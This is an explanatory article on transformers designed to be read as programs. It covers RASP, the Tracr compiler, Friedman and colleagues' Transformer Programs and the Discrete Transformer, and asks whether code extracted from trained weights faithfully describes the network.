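# Transformers designed to be read as programs, and whether the extracted programs are faithful

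## Transformers, RASP and the idea of a readable network

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences, such as the words of a sentence or the letters of a string. Most current language models are transformers. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs, until its outputs match a set of examples. The result is usually a collection of large tables of numbers that work but that nobody can read. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out, after training, what procedure those numbers implement.

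A smaller line of research restricts the network before training so that the trained weights translate into a short program. Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, did this with networks that convert to ordinary Python, and *Weights to Code* (2026) introduced the Discrete Transformer, which computes with explicit numerical variables. The networks are small, and so are most of the tasks, such as sorting a list, counting letters or checking brackets. The resulting code could solve the same task as the network without describing how the network solves it.

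### Inside a transformer

The input is a sequence of tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary. A token is typically a word or a piece of one in a language model, and a letter, digit or bracket in the tasks above. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers, usually by adding one vector for the token's identity to another for its position in the sequence.

These vectors are the first contents of the residual stream, which holds one row of *d* numbers for each position. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) described transformers this way in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In this description, the stream is a kind of shared memory, because any later layer can use what an earlier layer writes.

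A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. It consists of one or more heads, and each head multiplies every row of the stream by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To compute the output at position *i*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* with the key at every position *j*. These are the scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

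$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

The output at *i* is the average of all the values under these weights. (Many versions first divide the scores by a constant, which the example below leaves out.)

Suppose the query at some position is (1, 1), and the sequence has three positions with these keys and values:

| Position | Key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
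| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | 0.787 | 10 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0 | 0.107 | 20 |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0.107 | 30 |

The output is about 13.2, which is mostly the value at position 1 with some of the other two mixed in. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises the weight on position 1 to almost exactly one, and the output becomes 10 to six decimal places. With large enough scores, a head looks up the value at one position instead of blending several. If two positions tie for the highest score, they share the weight equally and the head returns the average of their values.

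The second part of a layer is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. It multiplies the row by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Small examples usually use the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. An MLP can approximate very complicated functions of a single row, but anything that depends on two positions has to pass through attention first.

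### Superposition

If the residual stream kept one variable in each of its *d* columns, reading a network would mostly mean labelling the columns, but ordinary training does not guarantee this. Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, and they usually treat a feature as a direction in the space of possible rows, i.e. a pattern across many columns. In a space with *d* dimensions, at most *d* directions can be at right angles to one another. When a network represents more than *d* features, some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

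In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition in very small networks. In one case, the network had to store five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning seldom active, it stored more than two by using overlapping directions.

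An example with five features in two dimensions shows why sparsity matters so much. The features' directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1, along either neighbour gives 0.31, and along the two far directions gives −0.81. A ReLU with a suitable offset subtracts 0.31 from every reading and sets the negatives to zero, which leaves only the active feature, at 0.69. When two features with one other direction between them are both active at strength 1, each reads 0.19, and the ReLU sets both to zero. The inactive feature between them reads 0.62 and comes out at 0.31, so the readout misses both active features and reports an inactive one. If features rarely occur together, the network makes this error only occasionally and can represent three more features than it has dimensions.

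Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, call this unwanted pick-up "interference". They also warn that polysemantic neurons, single units that respond to several unrelated features, don't prove superposition, though people often treat them as proof. Features at right angles to each other also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions are rotated away from the neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same point.

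Rotation makes it harder to read variables off an ordinary network, because no single column holds a variable. Superposition is a worse problem, because even a reading along the right direction contains traces of other features. Shi and colleagues note that the features of a trained network are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from its activations or weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes the corresponding interference in the weights as a central obstacle to moving from an explanation of one output to a general account of the model. A program is a general account, since it has to cover every input.

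Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their toy results carry over to large networks, and the question is still open. Even so, a method for extracting code cannot assume that a network stores each variable separately.

### RASP

Turning a transformer into a program requires a language in which such programs are natural to write. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time, have long had an obvious counterpart in finite-state machines. Transformers had nothing comparable until Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing language, in *Thinking Like Transformers*.

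A RASP program manipulates whole sequences at once. It starts with `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on). Elementwise operations, which correspond to the MLP, change each entry independently of the others. For example, `indices + 1` gives 1, 2, 3 and so on.

RASP models attention with two operations, `select` and `aggregate`. `select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a predicate, which is a yes-or-no rule about one key and one query. It returns a grid with a row for each query and a column for each key, and marks the pairs that satisfy the rule. `aggregate` takes this grid and a sequence of values, and for each row it averages the values in the marked columns. For instance, `select(indices, indices, <=)` marks, for each position, that position and everything before it. Aggregating the values 10, 20, 30 over this grid gives 10, 15, 20. The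 weights are cruder than in real attention because every marked position counts equally and the rest are ignored.

RASP is deliberately restricted. A program can't have loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A predicate can only compare two positions at a time. The number of nested `aggregate` steps in a task's RASP program gives a rough estimate of how many layers a transformer needs for that task.

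A histogram program labels each token with the number of times it occurs in the sequence:

```
same_tok = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
hist = selector_width(same_tok)
```

For each letter in the input "abbc", the first line marks every position with the same letter. `selector_width` counts the marks for each letter, so the result is 1, 2, 2, 1.

Attention computes averages, and the average of a row of ones is one however many there are, so attention cannot count matches directly. Weiss and colleagues solve this by putting a marker, written §, at the start of the sequence. Every position selects the marker in addition to its real matches. The marker has the value 1 and every other position has 0, so a letter with *w* matches receives the average 1/(1+*w*). An elementwise step then computes *w* as 1/*x* − 1, where *x* is that average.

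| Query | § | a | b | b | c | Average *x* | 1/*x* − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 2 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The whole task therefore needs one attention head and one MLP, or two heads and one MLP without the marker. Weiss and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer with one head and one MLP on histograms with the marker. The best of four runs reached 100% test accuracy, and its attention pattern looked very much like the program's.

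### From code to weights

Weiss and colleagues worked out the layout of a transformer for a given program but did not produce its weights. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) did so with *Tracr*, a compiler that takes RASP code, with a few restrictions, and outputs the weights of a working transformer.

Tracr first represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable could take, which is feasible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are finite. Each elementwise operation then becomes an MLP, which for non-numerical variables is a lookup table, and each select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. Tracr multiplies the attention scores by 100 by default so that, as in the numerical example above, the softmax gives nearly equal weight to the selected positions and nearly none to the rest. Finally, it assigns these MLPs and heads to layers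 and assembles the matrices.

The compiled network is readable because Tracr gives every variable its own set of columns in the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, throughout the network. One example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Of the 14 columns in its compiled network, 12 hold the input encoding, one holds whether the current token is "x", and the last holds the answer. A person can watch the numbers appear in the expected column at the expected layer.

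Compiled networks are less realistic than trained ones. *Tracr* describes its networks as sparse and inefficient, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that they often have more layers than they need and much wider streams than ordinary transformers. RASP is also not the only possible source language. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) compile a different symbolic language into a modified transformer. They too can account for every connection because they designed the network themselves.

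Lindner and colleagues also tried to make their networks more compact. They froze all the compiled weights and trained a single matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer columns, with a penalty for departing from the original network's output at each layer. The "x" counter shrank from 14 columns to 6 with essentially no loss. A sorting network also kept almost perfect accuracy after compression, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity, which would be 1 for a perfect match, stayed around 0.8. The compiled network had stored each token's destination using a separate column for each possible position, while the compressed one apparently stored it as a single number. Even with the penalty, a modest amount of training made the source code an inaccurate description of a network that still sorted almost perfectly.

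### From weights to code

The inverse problem is to recover a program from trained weights. Friedman and colleagues observe that RASP and Tracr offer no clear way to do this for an arbitrary transformer, and Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) still described the problem as open when they proposed their own method in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. One obstacle is superposition. The other is that a trained network may not be running the program a person would have written, or any short program at all. Theoretical results establish that transformers can carry out RASP-like computations, but not whether trained ones do.

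In two of Weiss and colleagues' experiments, the trained transformers did not fully match the RASP program for the task. A transformer trained to reverse its input reached 99.99% accuracy, and the head in its second layer matched the program. But the head in its first layer favoured the last position, whereas the program attends evenly to all positions to find the length of the sequence. For sorting, the RASP program needs two layers, yet transformers with one layer averaged 99.0% accuracy, so the program sorts correctly but does not describe how those networks sort. They probably count how often each token occurs and work out the sorted order from the counts, which is possible because the alphabet is limited.

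Transformer Programs and the Discrete Transformer avoid part of the difficulty by training only networks whose components have a counterpart in code. Even then, there are four different things to compare:

- The target task is the function that researchers train the network to compute, defined independently of the network. For the histogram, it is the rule that each token receives its number of occurrences.
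- The soft model is the network during training, when each discrete choice (which variable to read, say, or which key matches a query) is still a weighted mixture of options.
- The hard model is the same network once its single most likely option has replaced each mixture.
- The extracted program is the human-readable code that researchers produce from the hard model.

An extracted program is correct if it agrees with the target task, and faithful if it agrees with the network. Neither property guarantees the other, and neither shows whether the soft and hard models agree, because each step from one object to the next can change the answers. For example, a soft model may count correctly by blending two rules, only one of which the hard model keeps. An extracted program may also match the target task on every input while the hard model makes mistakes, as can happen if someone fits a tidy formula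 to slightly wrong outputs. The program then solves the task correctly but describes the network falsely.

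## Transformer Programs: networks restricted to lookup rules

Friedman and colleagues train networks in which the residual stream holds separate, named variables and each component applies a rule from a narrow family. They call a network that obeys both restrictions a Transformer Program. Together, the restrictions ensure that every attention head and MLP in the hard model maps a small set of possible inputs to a small set of possible outputs. Whatever a component's weights look like, one can therefore list everything it can do and turn the list into Python. The name "Transformer Program" can mislead, because the network is still a set of matrices trained by gradient descent, and the Python code is only produced at the end.

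The paper's smallest example shows most of the parts. The input alternates letters and numbers and ends with a letter, and the network has to output the number that followed that letter earlier in the input. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. If the final letter hasn't appeared before, the answer is "unknown". Inputs use four letters and four numbers and have up to ten tokens, including a marker at the start. The network has two layers with one attention head each and no MLPs.

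### Named variables

A categorical variable takes one of *k* values, and *k* is the same for every variable in the network. In the example *k* is 10, because there are ten positions and ten kinds of token (the letters and numbers, the start marker and a padding symbol). Each variable has its own block of *k* columns in the residual stream, with a 1 in the column for the current value and 0 in the others. At the input, each row has 20 columns, ten for the variable `tokens` and ten for `positions`.

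In an ordinary transformer, the matrix that produces a query can mix all the columns of the stream. A Transformer Program uses a gate instead. If the stream holds *m* variables, the gate is a list of *m* numbers, one of which is 1 while the rest are 0. Writing the gate as π and the *k* × *k* identity matrix as *I*, the query matrix is

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} \pi_1 I \\ \vdots \\ \pi_m I \end{pmatrix}$$

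Multiplying a row of the stream by this matrix copies the chosen block and drops everything else. Each head has three gates, which pick the variables for its query, key and value.

Each head also writes its output to a new block of *k* columns that no other component can change, rather than adding it to columns already in use. With *L* layers and *H* categorical heads per layer, the stream grows to (2 + *L* × *H*) × *k* columns, which is 40 in the example. Each variable has its own columns, so two variables can't end up in superposition. The layout is the same as Tracr's, but here training determines what each head reads and writes.

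### Attention as a lookup rule

A head's rule is a *k* × *k* grid of zeros and ones called the predicate matrix, with a row for each query value and a column for each key value. Each row contains exactly one 1, so the rule pairs every query value with a single key value. If *x* is the residual stream, the scores are

$$S = (xW_Q)\,W_{\text{predicate}}\,(xW_K)^\top$$

The score between positions *i* and *j* is 1 if the rule maps the query at *i* to the key at *j*, and 0 otherwise.

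This family of rules is much narrower than RASP's predicates. It includes "same letter", and also "previous position", since each position has only one predecessor. It excludes "less than", because a query of 5 would have to match 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that RASP programs for sorting rely on that comparison. In preliminary experiments they allowed several 1s per row, and found that the models performed about as well but were harder to understand. Their main experiments use the one-to-one version.

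An ordinary head averages the values it selects, but the letters *a* and *c* have no average. A categorical head therefore copies the value from exactly one position. Two defaults apply when the rule doesn't select exactly one. If no key matches, the head reads the first token, which is the start marker. If several keys match, it reads the closest one, and it reads its own position only when no other position matches. The network implements these defaults through small changes to the scores. It reduces a match's score with distance and gives the first position a score of 1 when no key matches.

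Head 1 in the example can set its three gates in 2 × 2 × 2 ways and has 10¹⁰ possible predicate matrices, which makes 80 billion combinations. That is too many to try one at a time, so training starts from the soft model's mixtures and gradually sharpens them.

### A learned program with two heads

Friedman and colleagues trained five networks on the letters-and-numbers task and kept the one with the lowest test loss. It answered every input in the held-out test set correctly. Slightly condensed and with most of its branches left out, head 1 looks like this in Python:

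```
def predicate_1(q_position, k_position):
    if q_position in {2}:
        return k_position == 1
    # ... further branches for the other positions

head_1 = aggregate(select_closest(positions, positions, predicate_1), tokens)
```

Each row of the predicate matrix becomes a branch of an `if` statement, and each gate becomes a variable name. The key and query are both `positions`, and the value is `tokens`. The library function `select_closest` contains the two defaults. For nearly every position, the rule selects the position just before it, so head 1 copies the previous token.

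Head 2 uses the result:

```
def predicate_2(token, head_1_output):
    if token in {"a"}:
        return head_1_output == "a"
    # ... likewise for "b", "c" and "d"

head_2 = aggregate(select_closest(head_1, tokens, predicate_2), tokens)
```

Its query is the current token, and its key is whatever head 1 wrote. In this task, each position can read only from earlier positions. On "a1b2b2a" the two heads write the following:

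| Position | Token | Head 1 writes | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | start marker |
| 1 | a | start marker | start marker |
| 2 | 1 | a | start marker |
| 3 | b | 1 | start marker |
| 4 | 2 | b | start marker |
| 5 | b | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | b | start marker |
| 7 | a | 2 | 1 |

At position 7 the query is "a". Head 1 wrote "a" at only one earlier position, position 2, so head 2 copies the token there, which is 1. If the last letter were "b", positions 4 and 6 would both match, and head 2 would copy the 2 from position 6 because it is closer. If it were "c", nothing would match, and head 2 would default to the start marker, which the classifier can translate into "unknown". Elhage and colleagues had already described this combination of heads in ordinary transformers in 2021, calling them induction heads.

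The table also shows how the program handles a query that should match nothing. A row of the predicate matrix can't be empty, so `predicate_2` pairs all the numbers with the padding symbol. Head 1 doesn't write that symbol for this input, so the numbers get the start marker by default.

The only mistake in the full code for head 1 is that position 9, the last one possible, reads position 0 instead of position 8. There is no later position to read the wrong value, so head 2 still finds the right number for every well-formed input of up to ten tokens, including untested ones. The classifier then only has to output that number.

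### Counting

Categorical heads copy values and can't count, so Friedman and colleagues added a numerical kind of head. The stream receives one numerical variable at the input, called `ones`, which equals 1 at every position. A numerical head has a predicate matrix like any other, but it selects all the matching positions and adds up their values:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_j S_{ij}\,\text{var}_j$$

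If nothing matches, the head outputs 0. With `ones` as the value and "same token" as the rule, a single numerical head counts how often each token occurs, as `selector_width` does in RASP. This is all the counting the histogram task requires, and it doesn't use the MLP that an ordinary transformer needs. The architecture therefore contains a good part of the solution before training begins, so a perfect score on histograms is weak evidence that the method can discover algorithms.

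The outputs are whole numbers with a known maximum. If inputs have at most eight tokens, a count lies between 0 and 8. A head in a later layer can add up these counts instead of ones, giving at most 64.

### MLPs as tables

An MLP reads a fixed number of variables, *l*, and writes one new categorical variable. If each input has *k* possible values, there are *k* to the power *l* combinations. All of Friedman and colleagues' experiments use two inputs, so with *k* = 8 the MLP can be written as a lookup table with 64 rows. A third input would raise that to 512.

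The MLP is an ordinary small network with a hidden layer and real-valued weights, followed by a step that keeps only the highest-scoring output. Nobody has to interpret these weights, because the conversion runs the MLP on every combination of inputs and records the results. This also works for numerical inputs, since their range is limited.

In practice the tables are often much shorter. One learned program for the double-histogram task, which asks how many different tokens occur as often as the current one, counts each token with a numerical head and passes the count to this MLP:

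```
def num_mlp_0_1(num_attn_0_1_output):
    if num_attn_0_1_output in {0, 1}:
        return 4
    return 0
```

Here both inputs were the same variable, and most counts led to the same output. The 4 and the 0 are arbitrary labels, which this part of the program uses to narrow down the answer without computing it. Label 0 means that the token occurs more than once, and the classifier then favours the answers 1 and 2. This makes sense because an input has only eight places, so if one token fills several of them, few others can occur equally often. Label 4 means that the token occurs once, and the classifier then favours answers above 1.

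In a program for Dyck-2, components work together across layers. The task is to judge, at each position, whether the brackets so far are balanced when there are two types of bracket. One head copies the previous token. An MLP reads that token and the current one, and outputs category 13 if a bracket closes one of the wrong type, as in "(}". In the next layer, another head looks for a 13 and copies it to later positions. Its rule is the same for 15 of the 16 positions, but from position 3 it looks for category 4 instead, an exception that a person would have no reason to write.

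### The classifier

After the last layer, a linear classifier turns the variables into an answer. Each value of a categorical variable has a weight for each possible answer. A numerical variable has one weight per answer, which the program multiplies by the variable's value. The program adds up the categorical weights and numerical products at a position and picks the answer with the highest total.

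These weights stay real-valued. In their conference slides, Friedman and colleagues describe the network as a "discrete feature extractor" followed by a "continuous feature classifier". The extracted program keeps the weights in a separate file and looks them up. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026), an audit of these programs, prints the code that does this.

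In the two-head program, the classifier does very little because head 2 has already computed the answer. Larger programs have dozens of variables, and the choice between two answers depends on a sum over all of them. That choice can be hard to follow even when each rule is clear.

### From the hard model to Python

After training, once every gate, predicate row and attention choice is fixed, the conversion turns each attention head of the discrete model into a predicate function and each MLP into a lookup function.

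The conversion also simplifies the code to make it shorter and easier to read. It groups query values that share a key into one branch, makes the most common output of an MLP its default, and removes branches the program can never reach. It also traces where each variable's values come from. Since head 1 in the example copies `tokens`, its outputs appear in the code as letters and numbers rather than as column indices.

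Friedman and colleagues call the resulting program "functionally identical" to the network. The program and the hard model start from the same variables. If they agree on every variable up to some layer, each component in that layer receives the same inputs and applies the same table, so they also agree on its output. Both use the same classifier weights, so they agree on the answer as well as every intermediate variable. This holds for every input of the permitted size, not only for a test set. A bug in the conversion could break the agreement, or possibly a rounding difference in the classifier's sums, but the method itself introduces no differences.

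The argument applies only to the hard model. Lee and colleagues evaluate the soft model, the hard model and the extracted program separately because the three may give different answers. The program also reproduces any mistakes in the hard model. This helps with debugging, because a person can run the program on an input it gets wrong, stop it at any line and see which variable has the wrong value.

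### Results on the RASP tasks

Friedman and colleagues tested the method on seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. Inputs had at most 8 tokens from a vocabulary of 8, except in the two bracket tasks, where they had up to 16 tokens. For each task, they sampled 20,000 different inputs, trained on 16,000 and tested on 2,000. They tried several network sizes with five random starts each, and reported the test score of the model that did best on a separate validation set. The scores are token accuracies, so an answer with one wrong token out of eight still scores seven-eighths.

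| Task | Required output | Layers | Heads per layer | Token accuracy (%) | Lines of code | Lines after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | The input backwards | 3 | 8 | 99.79 | 1,893 | 713 |
| Histogram | How often each token occurs | 1 | 4 | 100.0 | 324 | 160 |
| Double histogram | How many different tokens occur equally often | 3 | 4 | 98.40 | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | The input in order | 3 | 8 | 99.83 | 1,503 | 635 |
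| Most-frequent | Distinct tokens, commonest first | 3 | 8 | 75.69 | 1,880 | 666 |
| Dyck-1 | Whether brackets balance, one type | 3 | 8 | 99.30 | 9,975 | 892 |
| Dyck-2 | Whether brackets balance, two types | 3 | 4 | 99.09 | 5,406 | 733 |

Five of the seven programs scored above 99%. Only the program for the most-frequent task clearly failed. That task requires counting the tokens, ranking the counts and breaking ties by position.

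The programs are large for what they do. Reversing and sorting each need two layers with one head in RASP, while the best learned models used three layers with eight heads each. Some of that size may be unnecessary. *Learning Transformer Programs even better*, a student reproduction by Oosterlaar, Beekman and colleagues, repeated the search over a wider range of sizes. At the published settings, its accuracy usually matched or exceeded the original results. Sorting reached 100% with a single layer, which fits Weiss and colleagues' finding that ordinary one-layer transformers sort well. Histograms needed only one layer with two heads and two MLPs. The students also noticed that the original report lists a one-layer model for histograms, although the search it describes covered only two and three layers.

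Friedman and colleagues also trained networks without any numerical variables. Accuracy fell to 83.20% on histograms, 55.89% on double histograms and 64.13% on most-frequent, the three tasks that are mainly about counting. It stayed above 99% on the other four, reaching 99.99% on sorting. On the bracket tasks, networks with no counting heads did just as well at this length as networks with them, although the natural way to check brackets is to count those still open. An accurate bracket checker may therefore not be counting open brackets.

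### How a learned program sorts

The program for the best sorting model is too long to go through, so Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller model with two layers and four heads per layer. It scored above 99%, and its Python program is about 300 lines long, not counting the classifier weights. Its inputs use digits from 0 to 4 and have eight positions, the first and last of which are for markers.

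One head in its first layer uses the position as the query and the token as the key:

| Position | Digit the head searches for |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 |

If the input contains a 1, the head makes 1 a more likely answer at positions 1 and 2. If it contains a 4, the head makes 4 more likely at positions 3 to 6. For example, the input 2 4 1 0 4 sorts to 0 1 2 4 4, and the head favours 1 1 4 4 4, which is right only at positions 2, 4 and 5. This rule of thumb works because small digits usually end up near the front, but the classifier has to correct it with evidence from the other heads.

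Other parts of the program are more elaborate. Using an ordinary code editor's debugger, Friedman and colleagues found two heads in different layers that together carry a token from an early position to later ones and a token from a late position to earlier ones. They conclude that the learned programs mix "brittle heuristics and sensible strategies".

A person would normally sort by counting, for each token, how many others are smaller, which works for any length and any set of digits. The learned rules name particular positions and digits, so they make sense only for inputs of the size used in training. The extracted program accurately describes the network, which does sort this way, but it doesn't contain a sorting algorithm that a reader could use elsewhere. Oosterlaar and colleagues read the same 300 lines and found the logic hard to follow, though they say their inexperience with RASP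 may have contributed.

### Results on text

Real text has too many different words to give each one its own value, so for these experiments Friedman and colleagues describe each word by several learned categorical variables. The model for named entity recognition (finding the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence) uses four variables per word, each with 32 values. The network starts from pre-trained word vectors and learns how to divide the words among the values.

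The data were English news sentences of at most 32 words, and the vocabulary was the 10,000 most common words. Precision is the share of a model's marked names that are correct, recall is the share of the real names it finds, and F1 combines the two.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram baseline | 82.8 | 55.1 | 66.2 |
| Standard transformer | 80.4 | 62.7 | 70.5 |
| Transformer Program | 81.0 | 71.8 | 76.1 |

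The unigram baseline gives each word its most common label from the training data and ignores the rest of the sentence. The Transformer Program beats it by almost ten points, so it must be using context. It also beats the standard transformer, but that was a small network, not a pre-trained language model, and everything except its word vectors was trained from scratch on the same sentences.

To use context, one head in the program copies a word variable from the previous position. If that variable has the value `V03`, the classifier favours the label for a location. The words with this value include "at" and "In", which often come before a place, but also "Saturday" and "match". The code makes it easy to see that the network groups these words together in this variable, but it doesn't show why.

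The comparison was closer on four text classification datasets. The simplest model in the table is a bag of words, which classifies a text by the words it contains and ignores their order.

| Task | Bag of words | Standard transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question type | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Film review sentiment | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Subjective or objective | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
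| News topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

On sentiment and subjectivity, all three models score within a point of one another. The model that ignores word order does as well as either transformer, so these two datasets are a poor test of how much the restrictions hurt performance. Question type is a better test, and there the Transformer Program scores three points below the standard transformer.

### Comparison with standard transformers

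The abstract of *Learning Transformer Programs* describes the programs as performing on par with standard transformers of comparable size. That is fair for the text tasks, but Friedman and colleagues report that standard transformers did better on most of the RASP tasks. The exceptions were the two histogram tasks, where built-in counting may have helped the Transformer Programs.

Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum input length from 8 to 16 tokens, and then also doubled the vocabulary to 16. Both kinds of network got worse as the tasks grew, but the Transformer Programs got worse much faster and were over 50 percentage points behind in the hardest setting. Even that setting is tiny by the standards of ordinary language models.

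One possible explanation is that the restricted components cannot express a good solution, and another is that training fails to find one. The restrictions do limit the networks, since theoretical work shows that hard attention is less expressive than soft attention. But for many of the tasks, a person can write a perfectly accurate Transformer Program, and Friedman and colleagues conclude that training is the main problem. For example, a program with two layers and one head per layer can reverse sequences of any length, and its rules fit the one-to-one format. When they trained a network of that shape on length 16, three runs from different random starts reached token accuracies of only 23% to 24%. Oosterlaar and colleagues also found that their networks stopped fitting even the training data for reversal as they raised the maximum training length from 10 to 40.

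More flexible components are possible, but they make the code longer. For example, a head could rank all the keys for each query instead of selecting one, but the program would then have to list a full ordering for every query value. Numerical variables are harder to make flexible. In these programs, they are always whole numbers that come from counting. Friedman and colleagues considered letting the network learn its own numerical inputs, but an MLP that reads arbitrary real numbers may not be expressible as a finite lookup table.

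## The Discrete Transformer: from scalar variables to Python code

In *Weights to Code*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Yifan Zhang and colleagues replace the lookup tables of Transformer Programs with formulas. Their Discrete Transformer stores plain numbers. After training, a search program looks for short algebraic expressions that reproduce what each component does with those numbers. This makes the code much shorter and allows arithmetic on decimals. However, a fitted formula may not match the component it replaces, whereas a complete table always does.

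Zhang and colleagues also think that translating a network operation by operation is the wrong goal, because it only simulates the network at a low level. To them, extracting an algorithm means finding the more abstract rule behind the operations. Friedman and colleagues' sorting program, which has rules for particular positions and digits, illustrates their objection.

### A stream of plain numbers

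At each position, the residual stream of a Discrete Transformer is a list of numbers. It starts with the input, which is a single number in most tasks. Every component then appends one number to the end of the list:

$$h_{l+1} = \text{Concat}(h_l, o_l)$$

Here *h* is the list at layer *l* and *o* contains the new outputs. As in a Transformer Program, new outputs never overwrite earlier variables. Most benchmark tasks needed only one layer with two attention heads and two small MLPs, so their final list has five numbers. The extracted code calls them `V0` (the input), `V1` and `V2` (the heads), and `V3` and `V4` (the MLPs).

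Each component reads a fixed number of variables, *k*, and has to learn which ones. It does this with a grid of scores, *W*, that has a row for each input it needs and a column for each variable in the stream:

$$u = S(W_{\text{read}}, \tau) \cdot h_l$$

The sampling function *S* turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, and the temperature τ falls during training until one weight in each row is close to 1. Suppose the stream holds 7, 3 and 5, and the weights early in training are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The component then receives 0.2 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 4, which isn't the value of any variable. In the hard model the weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the component reads only the second variable and receives 3. A line of code can name the component's input only when that input is a single variable like this.

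### Attention that copies a number

An attention head selects one variable as its query and one as its key. Single numbers make poor queries and keys because multiplying them doesn't show whether they match. For example, a query of 2 and keys of 1, 2 and 5 would give scores of 2, 4 and 10. The largest key would have the highest score for every positive query, so the head could never pick out the key that equals 2.

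The Discrete Transformer therefore expands each number into a vector by piecewise linear encoding, which divides the range of values into intervals and gives each one an entry. The entry is 0 if the number lies below the interval, 1 if it lies above, and a fraction if it lies inside. With intervals from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 3, the number 1.4 becomes (1, 0.4, 0). A learned weighted sum of these entries can be highest for a value in the middle of the range. For example, with weights 1, 1 and −3, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 have sums of 1, 2 and −1.

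Writing φ for the encoding and *d* for its length, the score between positions *i* and *j* is

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\phi(x^{q}_i) \cdot \phi(x^{k}_j)}{\sqrt{d}} + b_{i-j}$$

The last term is a learned bias that depends only on the distance between the two positions. If the bias for distance 1 is much larger than everything else, the head reads the previous position, whatever the numbers are. Each position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

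The head's output is

$$o_{\text{attn}} = S(a, \tau) \cdot v$$

where *v* contains the values of a variable at each position, without any further processing. In the hard model, *S* puts all the weight on one position, and the head copies the number stored there. This is the same job as a categorical head's in a Transformer Program. But Friedman and colleagues also had numerical heads that added up all the matching values, and the basic Discrete Transformer has no equivalent. Its heads move numbers around and leave the arithmetic to the other components.

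### Small MLPs and a weighted sum

Zhang and colleagues split the MLP of an ordinary transformer into several independent sub-MLPs. Each one usually reads two numbers and outputs one:

$$o = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 u + b_1) + b_2$$

The vector *u* holds the two selected numbers, and σ is a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU. The hidden layer is deliberately narrow to limit what one sub-MLP can compute, so the network has to break a complicated function into simple steps that are easier to describe with a formula.

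After the last layer, a linear output head multiplies every number in the stream by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$\hat{y} = w_{\text{out}}^\top h_{\text{final}}$$

The output is therefore a number, whereas a Transformer Program's classifier picks one of several labels. Training minimises the squared difference between this number and the correct answer. For tasks with whole-number answers, Zhang and colleagues round the output to the nearest integer before scoring it.

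The output head can do some tasks almost alone. In the network for `sum_last2`, which adds the current number to the previous one, an attention head fetches the previous number and the output head adds the two without using the sub-MLPs.

### Matching heads to patterns

The encoding and the scores in a head involve many learned numbers, so a formula for the whole calculation would be long. Zhang and colleagues instead look at which positions the head selects on the validation data and compare these choices with two patterns.

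A head has a "fixed offset" if it reads from the same distance back nearly every time. To test for this, they average the head's attention over the dataset and check whether enough of it falls on a single distance. If the distance is 1, the head becomes one line of Python:

```
V1[1:] = V0[:-1]
```

This shifts the sequence by one place. The first position has no predecessor, so its entry stays at 0.

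In the other pattern, "windowed extrema", a head chooses a position by its value, reading the largest or smallest among the last *z* positions, including the current one. The test finds the true maximum or minimum in each window and counts how often the head selected it. Heads of this type appeared when Zhang and colleagues removed the sub-MLPs from a network that had to output the larger of two numbers.

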